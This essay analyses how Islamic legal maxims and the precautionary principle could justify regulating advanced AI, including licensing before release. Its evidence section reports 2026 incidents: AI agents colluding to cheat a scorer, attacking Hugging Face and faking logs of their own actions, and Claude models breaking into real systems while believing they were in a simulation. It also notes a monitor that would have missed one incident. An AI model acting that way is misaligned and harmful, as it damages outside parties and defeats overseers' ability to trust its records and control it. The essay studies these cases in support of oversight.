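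Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes look like living snakes. The essay also compares AI models to the golden calf because developers make them from human writing and art, as Moses's people cast the calf from their own valuables. Chaudhary distrusts talk of superintelligence and thinks its promoters exaggerate, for their own purposes, what the machines are. Chaudhary thinks that in a good future, individuals and whole societies could refuse AI without suffering for it.

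A jurist could turn this into an argument from blocking the means. Once hospitals and courts cannot work without AI, nobody can refuse it, so the state should restrict it before then. Chaudhary argues from Quranic stories and does not make that legal argument. An individual's right to refuse would give little protection against catastrophe, since someone who never uses AI is in as much danger from other people's systems as someone who does. Only a collective refusal that bound developers would help.

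The Canadian Muslim Journal editorial *Humility or Hubris* (2026) takes the danger more seriously. It compares the race to build superintelligence to the pride of Iblis, the Quran's Satan, and supports global limits, independent safety audits and a say for faith communities. It bases these proposals on humility and personal responsibility, and cites no legal maxim.

AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest to stating a legal rule. They write that Islamic law may block AI applications that could lead to greater harms, "even if those harms are not immediate or certain", and give the example of AI-generated religious content, which might accustom people to taking spiritual guidance from machines. This wording sets no minimum likelihood of harm, so it could justify blocking almost anything. Their conclusion has a better test, requiring restraint where harm is "credible and far-reaching", but they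 do not say what makes a harm credible.

Councils and officials have said less. All five sessions of the August 2025 Cairo conference, as listed by Fazal, were about muftis and fatwa institutions. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution on AI does not mention superintelligence. The Muslim Council of Elders brought religious leaders and technologists together in Geneva in July 2026, as Al Bayan (2026) reported in Arabic. In October, according to a later Al Bayan report, the council asked for religious leaders to help shape world policy on AI and climate change. The Muslim World League's *The Euromed University Conference Issues the “Fez Message”* describes a declaration that AI should serve peace and development. On 1 December, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported a senior religious official's warning that AI tools are not an approved religious reference.

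Engels, in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, finds no unified Islamic doctrine on these subjects. The way fatwas arise is a likelier reason for this than a lack of news, since the Arab daily Asharq Al-Awsat covered the debate over AI escaping human control in *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026). Fazal cites the historian Wael Hallaq, who holds that fatwas arose from real people's problems, not hypothetical cases. Few Muslims have yet asked a mufti whether they may build a superintelligence. But the cloning ban shows that a council can rule on something nobody has done.

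Christian leaders have been more visible on the subject. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names two evangelical leaders and a papal adviser among the signatories but no Muslim scholar, though the full list is much longer.

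### The evidence a jurist would have to grade

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages through a shared software repository and worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their task.

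They also researched how to fake or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained successful small-scale fakes. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One investigator, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

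In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

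Anthropic also reports findings that make the incidents less alarming. The models kept to the exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents.

These incidents are hard to place on al-Shatibi's scale. About 58 per cent of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but they were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, so the behaviour looks extremely rare. Yet in a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A regulator should give more weight to the rates among models that had the opportunity to cause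 such harm, because most of the transcripts Anthropic searched showed no sign of internet access.

Warnings of catastrophe go much further than these incidents. The Canadian Muslim Journal reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10 per cent if development continues unchecked. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method that taught chatbots to give useful answers, warned in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) adds that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but fears a superintelligence that arises when AI improves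 itself.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more. Other forecasters expect much slower progress than Christiano does. If they are right, people have more time to find a remedy, but the danger is not necessarily unlikely just because it is distant.

### The argument from conjecture

Muslim scholars have not yet argued over superintelligence in terms of the maxims, so the three arguments below extend the maxims beyond what jurists have written. A developer who opposed restrictions could argue as follows:

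1. Nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is more likely than not.
2. The less likely of two outcomes is mere conjecture.
3. The law gives no weight to mere conjecture.
4. A jurist therefore may not restrict AI to prevent a catastrophe.

Most of the estimates support the developer's view that catastrophe is the less likely outcome. Christiano told most of the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely way they would die, but that doesn't have to mean the chance is more than even. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of dying in an AI accident and a smaller chance of dying from each other cause, AI is the most likely cause even though the person will probably die of something else.

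The argument fails because it uses "conjecture" in two senses. On the scale of likelihood, the word means the less likely side, but in the Majalla's rule against mere supposition, it means a fear without evidence. The incidents of 2026 give some support to the fear of a takeover, so a jurist can fairly call that fear unproved but not groundless. Agents escaped their isolation, cooperated without permission and attacked outsiders, all of which would help a system take control. The incidents do not show that any system sought lasting power or could have kept it.

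The result also depends on whether the jurist judges developers one at a time. If ten developers each build a system with an independent 7 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its own system will probably not cause one, but the chance that at least one system will is about 52 per cent. A jurist who judged the whole practice, as Malik did with credit sales, could forbid what a jurist who judged each developer separately would allow. Real systems share methods and flaws, so their risks are not independent and the combined chance would be lower.

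### The argument from expert testimony

Someone who wants restrictions could reply that jurists should listen to the people who understand AI:

1. Jurists rely on experts for facts they cannot judge themselves.
2. Leading AI researchers warn of a catastrophe.
3. The word of reliable experts makes a harm probable.
4. People must act to prevent a probable harm.
5. Governments must therefore act to prevent an AI catastrophe.

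The argument confuses confidence in the expert with the likelihood of the harm. A jurist who trusts Hubinger completely learns that the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent, which does not establish that extinction is probable. Similarly, a patient who hears from a good surgeon that one in ten people dies during an operation still expects to live.

A supporter could repair the argument by instead using expert testimony, which might show that developers are very probably already exposing everyone to a serious risk. A judge can stop a dangerous activity before it hurts a neighbour, but jurists allowed this when the harm was certain or likely. The supporter still has to show that a 10 per cent risk is enough, which is a legal question that AI researchers cannot answer.

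#### Whose expertise counts

Researchers inside AI companies know the most about the newest systems, but they also have interests to protect. Chaudhary suspects that people exaggerate AI's powers for their own purposes, and this could apply to warnings as well as promises, since calling a product dangerously powerful may attract investors. Hubinger's statement is harder to dismiss as advertising, because he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

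A jurist might treat Hubinger's estimate as an admission, but under Article 78 of the Majalla, an admission is proof only against the person who makes it. The estimate was personal, so it would not strictly bind Anthropic, let alone a rival company. Outside investigators can provide better evidence about the industry. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies.

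Nobody is an expert on every part of the question. Engineers and forecasters can estimate when AI might do its own research. People who study models' behaviour can say whether a model would resist a shutdown, and security specialists can judge whether it would succeed. A council would learn more by asking each group about its own subject than by asking everyone for a single probability of catastrophe.

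A mistaken technical assumption could decide the ruling. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that developers can constrain AI's behaviour, and that harm generally arises because companies deploy immature systems, not because the systems can't be controlled. This fits Anthropic's incidents, which isolation would have prevented. But it may not be true of a superintelligence, and a jurist who assumed that it was true would dismiss Hubinger's warning without weighing it.

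### The argument from magnitude

A supporter of restrictions does not have to claim that catastrophe is probable. A stronger argument relies on its size:

1. The worse a harm is compared with the cost of preventing it, the less likely it has to be to justify prevention.
2. An AI catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity.
3. There is evidence that its likelihood is high enough to justify the cost of some precautions.
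4. Governments must therefore take those precautions, even if catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose a state can delay a new kind of AI for two years. The delay would postpone cures, and 500,000 people would die as a result. A catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and safety work during the delay would cut the chance of one by a fifth. These figures are invented, but the 10 per cent row matches Hinton's estimate.

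| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Dominant-probability test | Expected-loss test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 million | 18 million | Delay | Delay |
| 10% | 10 million | 2 million | Proceed | Delay |
| 1% | 1 million | 200,000 | Proceed | Proceed |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a jurist who acts only on dominant probability lets the developer proceed. A jurist who compares expected losses delays the system, because the delay is expected to save four times as many lives as it loses. The expected losses from delaying and proceeding are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 2.5 per cent.

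Disagreement among experts matters more under the expected-loss test. If five equally qualified experts put the chance of catastrophe at 50, 20, 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, the middle estimate is 10 per cent and the average is about 16 per cent. Both figures are too low to pass the dominant-probability test but high enough to justify the delay on expected loss. A jurist who believed only the two most sceptical experts, however, would let the developer proceed under either test.

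The claim that graver harms justify precautions at lower probabilities has some support among jurists. Al-Shatibi's grades don't account for the size of a harm, but Shia writers on the duty to repel probable harm do consider it, as do some modern Sunnis. Al-Ghazali's cases of the poisoned meal and the captives suggest that precautions requiring greater sacrifices need stronger evidence. A delay that led to 500,000 deaths would be a far greater sacrifice than a skipped meal, though it would differ from shooting captives because the state would be withholding cures, not killing patients. Still, a jurist who followed al-Ghazali would want much stronger evidence for the delay than for a rule that developers run hacking tests offline.

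Supporters of the prohibition on superintelligence can reduce the harm it would do by backing narrower AI. Hardin reports that leading figures want companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education instead. If such tools could produce most of the cures, a ban on superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths than a ban on medical AI. A developer who opposed the ban would have to show which benefits require a superintelligence.

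The magnitude argument is the best of the three, but it needs a safeguard against invented disasters. A jurist could require evidence of how a disaster would happen before considering its size. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how an AI takeover could happen. There is no such evidence that a new model would anger the spirits of the sea, so a jurist could dismiss that warning regardless of how many people were said to be at risk.

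### Present harms and possible catastrophe

A regulator with a limited budget may have to neglect a present harm to work on a possible catastrophe. Among present harms, AbuTaleb and colleagues mention the surveillance of Uyghurs, the use of AI to identify human targets in Gaza and Ukraine, and low-paid workers who process traumatic material for technology companies. Their criteria for setting priorities conflict here. A catastrophe would affect more people more severely, but the present harms are certain. Their rule that definite harms outrank speculative benefits does not settle this conflict, which is between two kinds of harm.

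The maxim that certainty is not overruled by doubt concerns what people should believe, so it does not establish that present victims come first. Today's surveillance is real however doubtful a takeover is, but it does not make a takeover less likely. A regulator deciding where to spend money needs the maxims for choosing between harms.

Suppose a regulator has twenty inspectors who help victims of blackmail with faked images. Moving two of them to test frontier models would leave 50 more victims a year without help. If the tests cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one in 100,000, they would save an expected 1,000 lives. This calculation favours moving the inspectors, but nobody could measure so small a reduction. A regulator who relied on such a figure could use similar guesses to move the other eighteen and abandon every victim. A jurist could reasonably allow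 some reassignment while requiring the regulator to keep a basic service for current victims.

Regulators can often address present harm and possible catastrophe with the same rules. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in in July 2026. If developers had to isolate hacking tests, monitor their agents and report break-ins, other companies would be safer, and a more capable system would be less likely to escape. A jurist who gave no weight to the risk of an AI takeover could support these rules because of the break-ins alone. The monitoring would have to be good, however. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

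Chaudhary's demand that people remain able to refuse AI could also serve both purposes. A hospital that kept enough staff trained to work without AI could treat patients who object to it, and could switch off a model that became dangerous.

Other measures help with only one kind of harm. Labels on faked videos do nothing to prevent a takeover, and a ban on superintelligence does not help someone facing blackmail today. Sometimes the aims conflict. If a state monitored everyone's use of AI to find dangerous projects, it would add to the surveillance that AbuTaleb and colleagues fear. They also want Muslim-majority societies to build their own computing clusters and foundation models, the large models that underlie many AI products, so that they depend less on a few American companies. If those societies joined the race to build the most capable systems, more developers could make a catastrophic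 mistake. Smaller models built for Arabic, Urdu, Farsi and Malay would reduce the dependence without adding much to that danger.

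## Public interest and the ruler's power to regulate AI

A jurist who concludes that an AI model is too dangerous to release cannot make its developer withdraw it, because fatwas and council resolutions bind the developer only if a government turns them into law. Jurists gave governments two main grounds for making new rules. One is unrestricted public interest (*maslaha mursala*), a benefit that no text specifically endorses or rejects. The other is *siyasa shar'iyya*, the ruler's discretion to make policy within the limits of Islamic law. Either could support a law requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models, but a government could also use either to silence its critics in the name of AI safety.

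### Interests that no text mentions

The texts directly support some benefits, such as the protection of property through the penalty for theft, and exclude other apparent benefits. Makdisi, in *Hard Cases and Human Judgment In Islamic and Common Law*, gives al-Ghazali's example of a ruler who had violated the Ramadan fast. The prescribed penalty was to free a slave, which would hardly deter a rich man. Al-Ghazali still rejected making the ruler fast for two months instead, because that would replace a rule in the text with one that merely seemed more useful. He added that rulers would lose confidence in scholars' opinions if they discovered scholars doing this.

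Traffic rules rest on an unrestricted interest, since no text requires drivers to stop at a red light but doing so saves lives. The usual conditions are that the benefit is real and general, and that it agrees with the texts and aims of the law. Mohammed applied these conditions to deepfakes.

Jurists disagreed about what gives such an interest its authority. Al-Ghazali thought that many passages taken together supported it, although no single passage did. Ibn Taymiyya thought that people could identify the benefit by reason, provided that nothing in the texts contradicted it. A rule against releasing an AI system that could kill millions would have a good basis on either view, since protecting life is one of the law's main aims. Cases are harder when serving the public means doing something a text forbids.

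### The captives used as a shield

Al-Ghazali discusses a case in which an enemy army uses Muslim captives as a shield. If the defenders don't shoot, the enemy will overrun the country and kill all the Muslims, eventually including the captives. If they shoot, they will kill innocent people. Al-Ghazali let them shoot because the law is meant to keep killing to a minimum.

He set three requirements. The interest must be *necessary*, meaning that it protects one of the five essentials, such as life. It must be *certain*, and it must be *universal*, meaning that it concerns the whole Muslim community. He used other cases to show what happens when a requirement is missing:

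| Case | Problem | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy in a fortress shelters behind a Muslim captive | The Muslims do not need the fortress and may not win it | They may not kill the captive |
| A boat will sink unless someone goes overboard | This would save only the people on board | They may not throw anyone out |
| A starving group could survive by eating one member | This would save only the group | They may not kill anyone |

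Critics could cite two verses of the Quran, 4:93 and 6:151, against killing the captives. Al-Ghazali replied that he was limiting those verses, not contradicting them, and that the survival of the whole community came before the life of one Muslim. He denied that this was a matter of numbers, since he thought jurists agreed that the many do not take priority over the few.

This makes the universal requirement very strict. A city of ten million is still a limited number of people, so al-Ghazali would presumably not let its defenders kill a captive to save it. Applied to AI, the requirement would cover a model that threatened humanity but not one that could help someone poison a single city.

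Makdisi compares the captives' case with that of the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory during the Canadian rebellion of 1837, killing two people. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, told Britain it had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Webster and al-Ghazali both set their standards for attacks that kill innocent people. It is a separate question whether a government must meet such a standard before it requires a company to fill in an application.

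### The Malikis and al-Tufi

Maliki jurists used unrestricted interest more freely. Al-Shatibi required the interest to be reasonable in itself, to agree with the law's aims, and either to protect something necessary or to relieve real hardship. He did not require it to be certain or to concern every Muslim. For instance, the Maliki rule on craftsmen's liability protected only the people who gave craftsmen goods to work on.

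The wider doctrine could also justify cruelty. Makdisi reports that Malik approved of beating a person accused of theft, but al-Ghazali opposed it. The accused may be innocent, and al-Ghazali thought torturing an innocent person was worse than losing whatever deterrence the beating provided. This is a good argument against the wider doctrine's results, but it does not show that every public interest must be certain, because al-Ghazali reached his answer by weighing one interest against another.

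The Hanbali jurist Najm al-Din al-Tufi (d. 1316) went much further. He took the no-harm hadith to mean that protecting people's interests is the law's supreme purpose. In his view, if an interest conflicts with a text, the interest limits how far the text applies. He excluded worship, where he thought people could know what God wanted only from the texts. Makdisi calls his position an extreme exception to the traditional view, though modern reformers such as Rashid Rida (d. 1935) drew on it. Critics usually object that it makes human reason the final authority in a law that is supposed to come from God.

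A government could regulate most AI without relying on al-Tufi's view, because no scriptural text gives companies a right to release a model. His view would matter if a measure conflicted with a text. Quran 49:12, for example, forbids believers to spy on one another. A state that wanted to read everyone's private messages to find dangerous AI projects could appeal to al-Tufi and argue that public safety limits how the verse applies. Under al-Ghazali's approach, the state would have to show that the danger was certain and threatened everyone.

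### Siyasa shar'iyya

Quran 4:59 tells believers to obey God, the Messenger and "those in authority". Jurists had to work out what this authority covered. In *The Ordinances of Government*, al-Mawardi (d. 1058), a Shafi'i judge in Baghdad, listed the ruler's duties, which included defending the country, enforcing judgments, keeping travellers safe and appointing trustworthy officials. Ibn Taymiyya based his book on government on this verse and the one before it, which commands people to return trusts to their owners and to judge justly. He treated public office as a trust, so an official who appoints an unqualified relative betrays the public.

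Ibn al-Qayyim explained most clearly how a ruler can act without a specific text. He quoted a debate between the Hanbali jurist Ibn Aqil (d. 1119) and a Shafi'i who accepted only policy that agreed with the sharia. Ibn Aqil answered that the Shafi'i was right if he meant that policy must not contradict the sharia, but wrong if he meant that the sharia must already have stated the policy. He pointed out that the Companions had made their own policies, as when Uthman burned copies of the Quran. Ibn al-Qayyim added that overly narrow jurists had done harm, because rulers who found no workable policy in the law invented their own outside it.

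Article 58 of the Majalla states a general limit on the ruler's discretion, that control over subjects depends on the public welfare. Al-Shafi'i had compared the ruler to an orphan's guardian, who manages the child's property but may not spend it on himself. Ibn Nujaym concluded that an order contrary to the public interest has no legal effect.

Under Article 1801, if the sovereign orders judges to follow one jurist's view because it suits the public interest and the needs of the time, they may not apply another's. If muftis disagreed about whether developers may let anyone download a model capable of hacking hospitals, a state could use this principle to adopt the stricter opinion, and its courts would enforce it even against developers who followed a more lenient mufti.

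### Restricting what is permitted

The presumption of permissibility does not prevent such an order, because a ruler may restrict permitted acts for a public reason (*taqyid al-mubah*). The Prophet once told Muslims not to keep meat from their festival sacrifices for more than three days. The following year he let them store it again and explained that he had restricted it because needy people had come to Medina. The restriction met a temporary need and did not make storing meat sinful in itself.

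Ibn Taymiyya thought a ruler's power to control prices depended on why they had risen. When prices rose in Medina, the Prophet refused to fix them, saying that he did not want to wrong anyone. Ibn Taymiyya took this refusal to apply when nobody was to blame for the shortage. If merchants withheld food that people needed, he thought the authorities could make them sell it at the normal market price. A government that restricts AI would similarly need to show that its reason applies to the models it restricts, so the danger from systems that can hack banks, for example, would not justify requiring a licence for a program that recognises handwriting.

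### The market inspector and the physicians

The Quran tells Muslims to command what is right and forbid what is wrong. *Hisba* is the public office based on this duty, and the official who held it, the *muhtasib*, mainly inspected markets. He checked weights and measures, looked for spoiled food and made owners repair dangerous walls. Al-Mawardi explained that the inspector, unlike a judge, may look for violations without waiting for a complaint. This matters for dangerous technology because the people at risk may not know there is anything to complain about.

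The inspector's control over physicians is the closest classical parallel to approving a model before release. Medieval historians report that in 931, after a doctor's mistake killed a patient in Baghdad, the caliph al-Muqtadir told the inspector to stop anyone from practising medicine until the court physician Sinan ibn Thabit had examined them. More than 800 people came forward. One old man admitted that he could barely read or write. Sinan let him continue if he treated only what he understood and bled or purged patients only for simple illnesses.

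Al-Shayzari's twelfth-century manual for inspectors also required a physician to write down what he observed and prescribed, and to give the patient's family a copy. If the patient died, the family could take the record to the chief physician, who decided whether the treatment had been negligent.

The caliph knew that incompetent people were practising and that patients could not easily identify them, so he made everyone take the examination, without needing evidence that any particular physician would kill someone. The case therefore supports checking a whole group before harm occurs. It gives less support to banning the group's work, since Sinan allowed even a poorly educated man to continue within limits. It also differs from the case of AI because one patient's death had already revealed the problem, and because Sinan knew how to test a physician, while an examiner may miss what a new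 AI system can do.

### Government approval before release

The MONITOR Act is a modern design for regulating AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in the US Congress on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations by independent organisations and could block dangerous models. States could keep their own stronger laws.

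Islamic law does not bind Congress, so the question here is whether a Muslim government could adopt this design. Answering it means extending the rules of the jurists above to AI, which they did not write about.

The public interest in regulating AI seems real and general. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents", and the break-ins of 2026 harmed companies that had not agreed to be part of any test. No scriptural text rules out regulation, because the government would be restricting a permitted act. The interest is also necessary in al-Ghazali's sense when AI endangers life, and universal when it endangers everyone. Preventing fraud could also count as necessary, because property is one of the five essentials, but it would not be universal.

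If al-Ghazali's three requirements applied to every new rule, the proposal would fail the requirement of certainty. Researchers who warn of catastrophe often put its likelihood at only around 10 per cent.

#### Why certainty probably does not defeat it

Al-Ghazali did not always require a danger to be certain. In the same book that discusses the captives, he considered a ruler whose treasury could not pay the army. If the soldiers left to earn a living, people would have reason to fear an invasion or a revolt. He let the ruler tax the rich to pay the soldiers, because each taxpayer would lose little compared with the life and property he would otherwise risk.

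Making a company wait for approval is much more like taxing the rich than shooting captives, because the company loses time and money but nobody kills an innocent person. Patients may still die if the delay postpones cures, so the length of the review matters. In the earlier invented example, a two-year delay led to 500,000 deaths. At the same rate, a 30-day review would lead to about 20,500. If the review cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by a fiftieth, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused whenever the original chance was above about 1 per cent.

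A government also makes two separate decisions under this design. It first requires every developer of an advanced model to apply for approval, then decides whether to refuse a particular model. To require applications, it needs evidence that some advanced models may be dangerous and that outsiders cannot tell which. Refusing a model takes away a product and its benefits, so that should require stronger evidence about the model itself. Sinan's treatment of the old man suggests a middle option between approval and refusal. The regulator could let hospitals use a model for diagnosis but keep it from running hacking tools.

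A strict follower of al-Ghazali could object that the tax had support elsewhere in the law, so it doesn't prove that other uncertain interests are enough. But the government could still rely on its power to restrict permitted acts. Al-Mawardi, who belonged to the same Shafi'i school as al-Ghazali, let inspectors supervise physicians and teachers before they had harmed anyone.

#### Whether approval at release is early enough

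A restriction must also serve the interest that justifies it. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in a test inside the company. The SAFE Act, a rival draft that Hashim and colleagues consider stronger, would require models to be tested before companies use them internally as well as before release. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

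Ordering developers to stop a model after release is milder than requiring approval beforehand, since most developers would never face an order. Such an order would be enough for a chatbot that the company runs on its own computers and can switch off, but too late for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government could therefore justify prior approval most easily for models whose release nobody can reverse.

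### The objection that rulers get a free hand

The same reasoning could make a bad government more powerful. A government could refuse to approve a chatbot because it answers questions about ministers' bank accounts, but claim that the chatbot threatens national security, which Resolution 258 also tells developers to protect. It could then monitor every citizen's conversations with AI to see who is planning an attack. At each step, an official could cite the public interest, and a state-appointed mufti could agree, much as Saudi scholars supported both the driving ban and its end.

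Makdisi concedes that no restraint can stop a judge or jurist who wants to decide arbitrarily. Since jurists can honestly disagree, an observer can hardly tell an honest judgment from a convenient one. The problem is worse when the person who declares an emergency also gains from it. In 1884, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a boy. The judges rejected the sailors' plea of necessity and asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" They worried that the person who stood to profit would decide. A president who can block a rival's favourite chatbot also stands to gain from declaring an emergency.

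Some writers would also weaken the public's ability to object to a ruler's restrictions. *The Impact of Sadd al-Dhari’ah* (2025) applies blocking the means to politics and concludes that giving sovereignty to the people leads away from the sharia's aims. The study concerns the source of law, not AI, and one can reject popular sovereignty and still want limits on rulers. But a ruler who blocked elections as a means to unbelief would remove one of the few ways to correct a mistaken or self-interested restriction.

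This danger also exists outside Islamic law. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a U.S. executive order of June 2026 that asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. That August, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced that Warner and four other senators, including Schiff, had written to the administration to complain of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's approach. A statute could make the process more predictable, but could also make an arbitrary power permanent.

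Without regulation, a few companies would still have arbitrary power, because they would decide what risks everyone else must bear. The objection is therefore a better argument for controlling the regulator than for having none.

### Controlling the regulator

Quran 42:38 praises people who conduct their affairs by consultation. Jurists have long disagreed about whether a ruler must follow the advice he receives or only listen to it. If he only has to listen, he can consult experts and ignore them, so a useful rule would at least make him publish their advice and explain any departure from it. Independent testers would help, but they need to be independent of both the companies and the government. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version of a related bill, under which a Commerce Department official would license and oversee testers. This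 might keep companies from choosing lenient testers, but a tester who fears losing a licence may also tell the government what it wants to hear.

Proportionality has a firmer basis in the maxims, because necessity permits only as much as it requires. Al-Mawardi applied a similar limit to surveillance. The inspector could not pry into private wrongdoing on suspicion alone. But he could investigate if a trustworthy person told him that a man had taken someone aside to kill him, because a killing is irreversible. By analogy, officials could search a laboratory after a credible report that it was building a system to attack a power grid, but they could not read everyone's conversations in the hope of finding such a laboratory.

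A developer or citizen also needs somewhere to challenge a regulator's decision. Al-Mawardi described courts of grievances (*mazalim*), which heard complaints that ordinary judges were too weak to handle, including complaints against governors and tax collectors. These courts are a good precedent for reviewing such decisions, but rulers often ran them personally or appointed the people who did. Ibn Nujaym's rule that an order against the public interest has no effect would protect a developer only if an independent judge could apply it. The regulator would also need to give written reasons so that the judge could test them.

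Supporters of unrestricted interest argue, in a passage Makdisi cites, that what was once a benefit can become an evil as times change. This is a reason to give an AI law an expiry date. A threshold that covers only the most dangerous models today may cover ordinary office software in three years, and the government may be slow to give up the power. The law could lapse after two years unless the legislature renewed it on published evidence. However, a divided legislature could let protection end just as models became more dangerous. A short extension while an independent court or council examined the evidence would reduce that risk, provided the government could not keep extending the law alone.

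## Comparison with the precautionary principle

Since the 1980s, many governments that do not apply Islamic law have used the precautionary principle to justify regulating a danger before anyone can prove it, especially in environmental treaties. Some Muslim scholars equate this principle with blocking the means. The two overlap, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about a danger whose probability is unknown, as may be the case with advanced AI.

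### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which states adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, states facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version is weak because it rules out only one reason for delay. A state could accept it and still decide that a particular threat was too unlikely to act on.

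A 1998 conference at Wingspread produced a stronger version of the principle, which says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, stresses the clause that puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public". For example, a company that wants to build a factory beside a fragile wetland would have to show that the factory would not damage it.

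In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the weak and strong versions of the principle. They call the weak version trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version incoherent, because regulations carry risks too. Stephen Gardiner and Steel himself have tried to state a version that avoids both criticisms.

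### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must either release or delay a new AI system without knowing whether it is dangerous. The figures below, in units of benefit and loss, are invented.

| | If the system is dangerous | If the system is safe | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
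|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −100 | +200 | −100 | 90 |
| Delay | −10 | −10 | −10 | 210 |

The maximin rule favours delay because the most a government can lose by delaying is 10, while it can lose 100 by releasing. But a government might prefer to minimise its greatest regret, meaning how far it could fall short of the best result available. Delaying a safe system leaves it 210 units short, while releasing a dangerous one leaves it only 90 short, so the regret rule favours release. Steel points out that scholars have proposed both rules as readings of the precautionary principle, even though they conflict.

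Gardiner avoids such conflicts by using the maximin rule only under four conditions, which Steel summarises:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Any alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

Al-Ghazali's man with the poisoned meal comes close to meeting all four. He cannot tell whether the stranger is lying, he avoids the venom by not eating, he loses only a meal, and eating might kill him. Restrictions on AI rarely fit so well. In the table, delay could forfeit 200 units of benefit, which is not a small loss. One country's ban might also fail to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer abroad could still cause one.

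Steel objects that almost any sensible rule recommends precaution in such an easy case, so Gardiner's conditions give little guidance when precautions require large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects a core principle, arguing that several practices from navigation better fit people's intuitions about precaution.

### Steel's tests of proportion

Steel lets the precautionary principle vary with the case. Each version specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. In one of his examples, if some scientific evidence shows that an activity will do irreversible harm, people should replace it with an alternative where feasible.

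The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel breaks down into two tests. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheaper of two consistent precautions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel argues that global warming could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule against catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

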